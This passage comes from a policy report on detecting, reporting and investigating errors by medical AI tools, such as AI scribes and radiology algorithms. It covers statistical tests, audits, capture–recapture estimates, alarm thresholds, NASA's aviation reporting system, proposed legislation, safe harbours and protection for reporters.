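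Independent reports could be hard to get from clinicians. One physician wrote almost a third of the San Francisco comments, and if that physician had mostly seen patients with interpreters, one person's habits could have shown up in the test as a fault in the scribe. Counting only a few reports per person would help.

The groups can also be things other than patients. Dai and colleagues suggest that the same test could find a badly made batch of a medicine. A hospital could use it to compare software versions, scanners or clinics. If a new speech model handled 30% of visits but accounted for 70% of wrong-dose reports, the hospital would have a good reason to look at the update.

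Nobody appears to have tried the betting test on clinical AI. The researchers applied it to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They checked 29 groups defined by age and sex, allowing a 10% chance of any false alarm. With β set to 2, the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. These results are impressive, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

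Their other test used real mortgage decisions with simulated complaints, because no complaint system existed. It was harder because there were 115 groups and the differences between them were smaller. The betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag its first group with β at 1.2, depending on who complained, and about 4,600 to 16,400 with β at 1.8. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows.

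These results suggest that a few dozen reports can reveal a large difference between groups, but a modest difference may take hundreds. At the rate physicians commented on the San Francisco scribe, collecting 403 to 638 reports would take 14 to 22 months. That is too slow for an early warning, so a single hospital would need more reports or another source of evidence.

### Checking reports against a second source

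Most of these calculations are missing the share of errors that staff report. A second source of data can supply it, and can also reveal errors that staff seldom report. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* compared incident reports with chart reviews for patients who had died. Problems with diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8% of the incident reports and 16% of the problems found in the charts. The patients who died were not typical, but a difference this large suggests that incident reports are a poor way to find diagnostic errors, including those to which AI contributed.

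The most reliable second source is an audit of a random sample. For a scribe, auditors could listen to 200 recordings a month and compare them with the drafts. Because the hospital chooses the sample, the result doesn't depend on which physicians like to give feedback. But if only one draft in 2,000 contains a wrong dose, auditors would probably find none in 200, so audits work best for common errors.

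A hospital can record the edits clinicians make to every AI draft. To catch small corrections, such as "40" to "14", it could count the edits that change a number next to a drug's name. If that count rose from 5 to 50 per 10,000 notes after an update, the hospital would have a warning even if nobody had filed a report.

A fall in edits would be harder to interpret, because clinicians may be checking less. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran into this problem in a simulation at two NHS trusts. Eight clinicians accepted or rejected AI readings of old chest X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement did not rise at one trust, but at the other the estimated chance that a clinician accepted the AI's reading rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The researchers had no independent record of the correct answers,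 so they could not tell whether the rise reflected justified trust or automation bias. A hospital could tell the two apart by auditing a sample of unedited drafts.

A hospital can check AI that reads scans by comparing its results with the radiologists' reports. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, manual comparison was a fairly common kind of audit, but ten participants did no monitoring, often because their projects were still at an early stage. Some hospitals do much more. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into practice and has recently increased its monitoring of them, according to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026).

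The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry automates this comparison. Hospitals submit the AI's results and their radiologists' reports with patients' identities removed. A language model checks whether each report records a finding such as a brain haemorrhage. The registry calculates how often the AI and the radiologist agreed, and compares the hospital with similar ones and a national benchmark. It covers 12 uses, including detecting brain haemorrhage and collapsed lung. Hospitals can look into individual disagreements themselves (American College of Radiology, 2026).

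The registry lets hospitals calculate how often radiologists and the AI disagree. It could show that a head CT tool disagrees with radiologists twice as often at one hospital as at similar ones, a pattern no individual radiologist could see. But if a radiologist trusts the AI and both miss a haemorrhage, the registry records an agreement. Hospitals would have to learn of such errors from another source, such as a later scan or a report by the treating physician.

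The language model can also misread the radiologist's report, which is why the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* calls the model's answers "surrogate ground truth". In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), nine language models looked for brain haemorrhages in reports on 29,766 head CTs. The best score was 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Newer models would probably do better, but even a low error rate matters when real misses are rare. Suppose a hospital does 2,000 head CTs a year and its AI misses four haemorrhages. A language model that misreads 1% of the reports would create about 20 false disagreements, and staff would have to sort through them to find the four real misses.

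### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A hospital with two sources can estimate how many errors both of them missed. The method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals. Suppose staff report 40 errors by a scribe in a month, auditors find 50, and ten are on both lists. Staff had reported ten of the auditors' 50 errors, or 20%. If they also reported 20% of all the scribe's errors, their 40 reports imply a total of about 200:

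40 × 50 / 10 = 200

The two lists contain 80 different errors, so about 120 of the estimated 200 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because it depends on the small number of errors that appear on both lists. With seven errors on both lists, the estimated total would be 286, and with 14 it would be 143.

The method assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an error on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Errors that are easy to see break this assumption. Suppose the scribe actually made 100 obvious errors and 1,000 subtle ones:

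| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the scribe | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Reported by staff | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Found by auditors | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Expected on both lists | About 10 | About 0 | About 10 |

The hospital would again see 40, 50 and ten, and estimate 200 errors when there were 1,100. This is positive dependence, which makes the estimate too low. It can also arise if auditors hear about a reported problem and look harder for it. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, gives a similar example: if the police and labour inspectors know about a death at work, the physician who examines the body has probably heard about it too.

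Negative dependence makes the estimate too high, and a badly designed audit of scribes could easily create that dependence. Physicians mostly report errors they have just corrected, so auditors who read only the signed notes can't find those errors. The overlap might then be two instead of ten, and the estimate would jump to 1,000. Auditors should check the original drafts.

With only two lists, it is impossible to tell whether they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources for this reason. For a scribe, the third source could be edit logs. It could also be software that searches medical records for safety events, such as the tool in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But adding a source doesn't help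 with errors that none of the sources can detect, such as a symptom that the interpreter never passed on.

### Sorting reports with language models

A large hospital group can receive more safety reports than its staff can investigate. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* used 101,239 reports from a Canadian health system to develop models that rank reports by severity, so that staff can start with the most severe events.

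Ranking reports by harm makes sense for events that have already hurt someone, but it could hide early warnings about AI. A physician's report that an AI scribe wrote "40 units" and that nobody was hurt would rank low, and so would the next nine like it. For reports about AI, it would be more useful to have a language model group similar reports, even when they word the problem differently, and show which groups are growing.

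Language models can also discard or misplace reports. In San Francisco, the filtering step lost the complaints about interpreters. A hospital can estimate how many serious reports its model misses by reading a random sample of those it ranked low. Suppose the model ranks 1,000 reports, and staff read the top 100 and a random 50 of the other 900. If two of those 50 are serious, there are probably about 36 serious reports among the 900, and the model needs improvement.

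In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to identify the root causes of 19 radiotherapy incidents from written descriptions. A model might suggest causes that an investigator hadn't considered. But it works only from the written description, and few people record that AI was involved, so investigators should treat its answer as a list of things to check.

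### Deciding when to act

A low alarm threshold catches problems sooner but wastes more time. Suppose a hospital has 50 AI tools, each of which normally gets two reports a month. The table shows what would happen at three thresholds, assuming that reports arrive independently:

| Reports in a month that trigger an alarm | False alarms a year across 50 tools | Chance of an alarm in the first month if a tool's reports rise to eight |
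|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 32 | 90% |
| 6 | About 10 | 81% |
| 8 | Fewer than 1 | 55% |

The best threshold depends on what the hospital does after an alarm. It can tolerate 32 false alarms a year if each one means spending an hour replaying ten recordings, but not if each one means turning off the tool. A hospital could use two thresholds, with a quick check at five reports and a full review at eight. It should act before reaching either threshold if a single report describes a dangerous error that the tool repeats when someone replays the case. For example, six wrong doses in 20 replays are better evidence of a problem than a month of report counts.

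Automatic monitoring involves the same choice. Luis and colleagues tracked how often two AI products reported each finding on chest X-rays. They kept a running total of evidence that the odds of a finding had doubled or halved, and set the alarm to go off by mistake in about 5% of simulations. Four alarms went off. A hospital that kept 40 of these running totals would expect about two alarms even if neither product had changed, so an alarm is a reason to look at the images but doesn't prove that the AI has drifted.

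Drug regulators accept many false alarms. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential safety signals in detail in 2025. Only 33 validated signals went on to the agency's expert committee, about one for every 36 reviewed. National regulators contributed another 27. Of these 60 signals, 26 led to a recommendation to change the information for patients and clinicians, and 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year. Under a separate pilot scheme, drug companies sent 61 signals in almost eight years, and regulators confirmed one.

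A hospital can't do that much review, and staff who investigate dozens of false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. The hospital can reduce the burden by keeping the first check quick and concentrating on tools whose errors could cause serious harm. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop using a tool, because that decision is harder once staff depend on the tool. The American College of Radiology and a partner society adopted guidance in 2026 that imaging departments should define such "stop rules".

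Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that a reporting system should include this step from the start. In their proposal, people report problems with one particular AI system, an organisation analyses the reports together over time, and certain results trigger action. In their example, clinicians at a hospital submit comments about an AI scribe, along with the scribe's text and their edit history. If the reports show that the scribe tends to make mistakes with drugs that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital tells the vendor and gives its clinicians new instructions.

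The researchers contrast two US systems. The consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together. The vaccine reporting system looks for patterns across reports and has discovered several side effects. The comparison is suggestive, but the systems also differ in many other ways.

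The proposal leaves open who should run such a system for medical AI. A vendor knows when it updated the software and can reverse the update, but it may ignore the results. An outside body can apply public pressure, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money. A hospital has the edit logs and can change how staff use the scribe, but it can't change the scribe itself.

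## Should reporting be compulsory, and how should reporters be protected?

Federal law requires device manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report some AI failures, but reporting is voluntary for nearly everyone else. Some reformers want to extend the legal duty. Others would rather make voluntary reporting safer, or focus on testing because staff miss so many errors.

### The case for a legal duty

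Voluntary reporting puts candid companies at a disadvantage. If one AI scribe vendor published its dosing errors and its competitors did not, hospitals might wrongly conclude that its scribe was the worst. A legal duty to report would apply to every vendor and could set common definitions. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that were hard to compare.

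Compulsory reporting also misses incidents, since hospitals fail to make most of the external reports required of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of vaccine reactions. It suggests that reporting works better when reporters want the problem fixed or get something in return, such as legal protection.

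A duty to report would be especially hard to enforce on individual clinicians. A regulator can look for deaths that a hospital failed to report, because deaths leave records. But it would have to search the edits to millions of notes to catch a physician who changed "40" to "14" and told nobody. Even full compliance would reveal only the errors that staff notice and link to AI.

A legal duty therefore makes more sense for organisations and for serious harm, although hospitals resist that too. Hanson (2026) describes their opposition to a bill requiring them to report events such as major medication errors to the state, in *Iowa hospitals oppose mandatory reporting of major medical errors*. A law like this could cover the insulin overdose, but it would help to find AI errors only if the reporting form included a question about software.

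### How NASA collects reports from pilots

The best-known voluntary reporting system is in aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

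The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976. The FAA chose NASA because it expected people to report more freely to an agency that does not enforce aviation rules.

Anyone can send NASA a report, though most come from people who work in aviation. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for details, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it, but NASA cannot order a fix.

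The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. If the FAA learns from another source that the pilot broke a rule, the strip can prevent a fine or a suspension. For this protection, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) requires that the violation was inadvertent, that the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years, and that the report went to NASA within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

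NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts lead to small fixes. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a piece of pavement for an area in use. NASA says the reports also contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits crews to essential tasks during critical parts of a flight. But it admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

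### Where hospitals differ

The FAA can offer pilots this bargain because it controls the penalty they fear. A physician is more likely to fear a lawsuit, an employer or a licensing board, and no single agency can protect physicians from all three. Immunity from lawsuits could also take compensation away from an injured patient, whereas the FAA gives up only a government penalty when it waives a fine.

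Aviation's protection for reporters also does not cover accidents. A hospital system with the same rule would protect the physician who caught the "40 units", but not the one who signed the note and whose patient ended up in intensive care. Other rules require reports of aircraft accidents, and a report to NASA does not replace those reports, so aviation does not rely on voluntary reporting alone.

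NASA can destroy the original report because the pilot's account usually contains the lesson. Investigating an AI error requires the draft, the recording and the software version, which the hospital or vendor may hold. Nobody can find those records without the patient's name and the time of the visit, so an AI reporting system would have to collect the records before removing identities. It might also have to deal with several companies, since one may supply the speech model, another the scribe and a third the health record.

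The biggest difference from aviation is that a physician who signs a wrong dose may never find out, whereas a pilot who descends too early often finds out within minutes from an instrument or a controller. Confidentiality can persuade people to report errors they know about, but it cannot help with errors they never noticed.

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network already has several of NASA's strengths, including independence, confidentiality and expert investigators, but it cannot offer legal immunity. NASA can also send its alerts to the FAA, whereas there may be no regulator with authority over an AI scribe that ECRI warns about.

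### Combining compulsory and voluntary reports

CSET recommends a hybrid system in which organisations would have to report certain incidents to an independent body, while professionals and members of the public could choose to report others. A separate agency would investigate the most significant incidents, as accident boards do in transport. One set of minimum requirements would apply across sectors, and each sector could add its own.

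Bommasani and colleagues also favour combining compulsory reports from AI developers with voluntary ones from users. They wrote about general-purpose AI models, but much of their reasoning applies to hospitals. They would begin with a narrow definition of what people must report, because broad criteria in other fields have made useful information hard to find. But a narrow definition excludes unexpected harms, which they consider an important reason to collect reports. Voluntary reports can capture these harms, since a nurse can describe an error that no regulator thought to list.

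One of their suggestions is to exempt a developer from compulsory reporting if it tested its product thoroughly before release and published a summary. This would suit medicine badly, because a head CT tool can pass every test before release and then perform poorly with one hospital's scanner. The exemption would remove reports about the failures that earlier testing couldn't find.

Cost is another difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting is relatively cheap because organisations have to act only when something goes wrong. Yet they cite an estimate that running a compulsory cybersecurity reporting scheme and reviewing the reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. For medical AI, the government would need clinicians as well as engineers to read the reports.

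Bills before Congress in 2026 proposed both compulsory and voluntary reporting, but for AI in general, not medicine. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, introduced in the House in June, would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office. PYMNTS reports that they would have seven days to do so. The bill would be unlikely to cover a clinical error such as a misheard insulin dose.

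The insulin error might fit the voluntary system described in Quiver Quantitative's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Under that bill, NIST, the federal standards agency, would collect reports of AI flaws, and the bill's definition of a flaw is broad enough to include failures and adverse events. A third bill, listed in AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), is meant to improve the tracking of AI safety and security incidents. None of the three appears to have become law, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

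FAS, a science policy group, has proposed a national hub for AI incidents, with forms that allow detailed reports but require very little information. Such forms would suit busy physicians, provided somebody followed up on the shortest reports.

### Regular updates and tests

Reports of individual events cannot reveal an error that appears only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. Any one of those predictions could be reasonable, so no single case would prompt a report.

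One proposal would have manufacturers update the FDA every quarter when they have significantly changed a model's training data or the conditions in which people use it. The updates would also cover how well the model performs in different groups of patients and whether similar patients get similar results. For instance, a skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin might wrongly flag more harmless moles on pale patients.

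This is a better way to find such failures than asking for more individual reports. But Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about. Hospitals would therefore have to tell the maker of a head CT tool about new scanners and missed haemorrhages.

Babic and colleagues also want an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. The workload seems manageable, because their data contain only 86 reports labelled as injuries or deaths in 14 years, or about six a year. But waiting for the investigation would delay the warning to the FDA. It would be safer to file the report at once and correct it after the investigation.

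They also suggest labels showing which patients a device was trained and tested on. ONC has decided to stop requiring similar information about predictive tools.

Another option is to retest the product. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, recommends periodic retesting or performance monitoring for unpredictable AI devices that pose a medium or high risk. Manufacturers could reuse their original test data, which would save hospitals money. Retesting with that data could show that an update had damaged the software, but it would not reveal a problem with a hospital's new scanner, because the original test images did not come from that scanner. Paragon allows for further tests with a hospital's own data, which would be essential in this case.

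Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, who favours recurring tests, doubts that federal policy could adapt quickly enough to new AI tools. He said at an event covered by Healthcare Innovation that a public-private partnership could provide a uniform evaluation instead. Hospitals would then not each have to design their own tests. But a partnership with no legal powers would depend on vendors agreeing to take part.

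### Safe harbours and secrecy

A safe harbour protects people from a legal penalty if they meet certain conditions, as pilots do when they report to NASA within ten days. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider safe harbours or other liability protections for sharing AI safety information. Some hospitals are unsure of the limits of the existing privilege for reports to Patient Safety Organizations. A new rule could extend protection to reports that hospitals send to vendors, ECRI or other hospitals.

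Researchers at Duke-Margolis, the institute where two of the three white paper authors work, have also proposed safe harbours to California's policymakers. CHCF (2026), a California health foundation, describes these as tied to recognised risk management frameworks, so a hospital could presumably earn protection by following approved practices. This rewards preparation more than candour, because a hospital could have excellent policies and still tell nobody about its AI scribe's errors. Lawmakers could fix that by making reporting a condition of protection.

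The main objection to safe harbours is that secrecy can hurt patients. If the hospital's report on the insulin overdose is secret, the patient may never learn that a scribe wrote the dose. Other hospitals may go on using the same scribe without a warning. NASA largely avoids this problem because it conceals who was involved but publishes many of the events in a searchable database. A safe harbour for AI could make a similar distinction:

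| Information | Treatment under a narrow safe harbour |
|---|---|
| The reporter's name | Confidential |
| The reporter's account of their own mistake | Nobody could use it to sue or discipline the reporter |
| The draft, recording, software version and signed note | The patient could obtain them and use them in court |
| The fact that AI contributed to the harm | The hospital would have to tell the patient |
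| A description of the error without names | Other hospitals could read it |

Some hospital lawyers would consider this protection too weak, because a patient could still prove her case with a recording and a draft. But protecting those records too would hide evidence of what happened to her, which is hard to justify when nobody has shown how many AI reports the fear of lawsuits prevents.

Removing names may not be enough in a small town, where an unusual injury could identify the patient. The published version of the report could leave out the hospital and the exact date, while investigators keep both.

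### Protection from employers

Staff may also fear that reporting will get them into trouble at work. ECRI (2026) ranked failures to recognise and report harm fifth on its list of patient safety concerns for the year, and a culture of blame eighth. Many whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law, but an AI scribe's error in transcribing a dose may not violate any. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider broader protection based on good-faith reports of risk, although they were writing about people who work with AI developers.

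The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from October 2025, would protect clinicians more directly. Employers would have to let them give feedback on AI outputs, including wrong or biased ones. Employers could not retaliate against someone for seeking help with an AI concern from the employer, a government body or a workers' representative. Fines could reach $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations.

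The bill does not clearly protect a nurse who reports to ECRI or the vendor. It covers AI that supports decisions, so it may not apply to a scribe that only drafts notes. It would restrict employers' sharing of data on how often a particular clinician overrides the AI, but the restriction would not apply in malpractice cases, where many clinicians would most want it.

California came closer to passing such a law. Its AB 2575 would have let workers who suffered retaliation complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The California Legislature's *CA AB2575* would also have barred a vendor or hospital, in lawsuits over decision support software, from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software ended its own liability.

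Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that he signed another bill that keeps professional judgment with clinicians. Clinicians therefore remain responsible for judging AI outputs, without the new protection the vetoed bill would have given them for disagreeing with those outputs.

### Should patients know, and be able to report?

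Joyce and colleagues warn that even patients who report harm may not mention AI, because they seldom see the AI tools used in their care. The woman with diabetes could be the best person to catch the wrong insulin dose. If her visit summary included a note that AI had helped to write it and a request to check her medicines, she might notice "40 units" before another doctor relied on it.

A notice is less useful when patients cannot check the output. A man with a fever, for example, cannot tell whether his sepsis score is too low. A form that listed every algorithm in a large health system would probably go unread. Hospitals could instead add a short notice to the notes, messages and chatbot answers that patients can read, and publish a list of their other tools. They should not use the notice to shift responsibility for finding errors onto patients.

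Consent is another reason to tell patients about AI scribes, because these tools record private conversations. EisnerAmper, a consultancy, describes class actions over whether patients understood that ambient AI would be used during their visits.

Patients also need somewhere to report. The FDA may have no authority over an AI scribe, and ECRI's network is meant for clinicians and healthcare organisations. A hospital's complaints staff may be the most practical route. At Duke, patient relations staff file safety reports, and they could add the AI flag when a patient complains about a wrong dose in a note.

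### Warning every customer

The airline that warned only its own pilots in 1974 was not unusual. Today, a hospital can correct an AI scribe's error, warn its staff and tell the vendor, but patients elsewhere may still be at risk. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to require vendors to highlight updates that may affect safety. That would help, but a contract with one hospital doesn't oblige the vendor to warn the others.

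A law could require vendors to notify every customer using the affected version once they confirm a repeatable error that could seriously harm a patient. In the insulin case, replaying the recording would confirm the error, and the notice could say that the scribe confuses similar-sounding numbers without naming the hospital or the physician. Without this threshold, customers might get notices about every misspelling and stop reading them.

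The same error can also affect a competitor's product. Bommasani and colleagues note that different developers' models often share vulnerabilities, and call for a way to warn everyone who may need to act. If two AI scribes use the same speech model, its supplier should warn both vendors. An independent body such as ECRI could warn hospitals when the companies do not know who else is affected.

### Small hospitals and clinics

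Any new duty would be hardest on organisations with the fewest staff. Joyce and colleagues fear an "AI divide" between health systems that can monitor their tools and those that cannot. They suggest that Medicare's quality measures could encourage hospitals to build safety programmes, and they want policymakers to make technical support available to poorer ones. The support should come first, because otherwise the quality measures would mainly reward hospitals that already have the staff.

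Exempting small practices, as lawmakers often do, would leave the same gap that exists in device reporting. Physicians' offices are already exempt from reporting device failures, and they are among the places where AI scribes are most useful. As an example of exemptions for small organizations, Bommasani and colleagues mention that US businesses with ten or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping records of workplace injuries.

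It would be better to ask less of small clinics. Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring more documentation for more severe incidents. A two-physician clinic could send three sentences about a near miss, and the vendor could supply the draft, the version and the settings. The clinic would have to do more only if a patient suffered serious harm, and even then a regional hospital or an outside safety body could lead the investigation.
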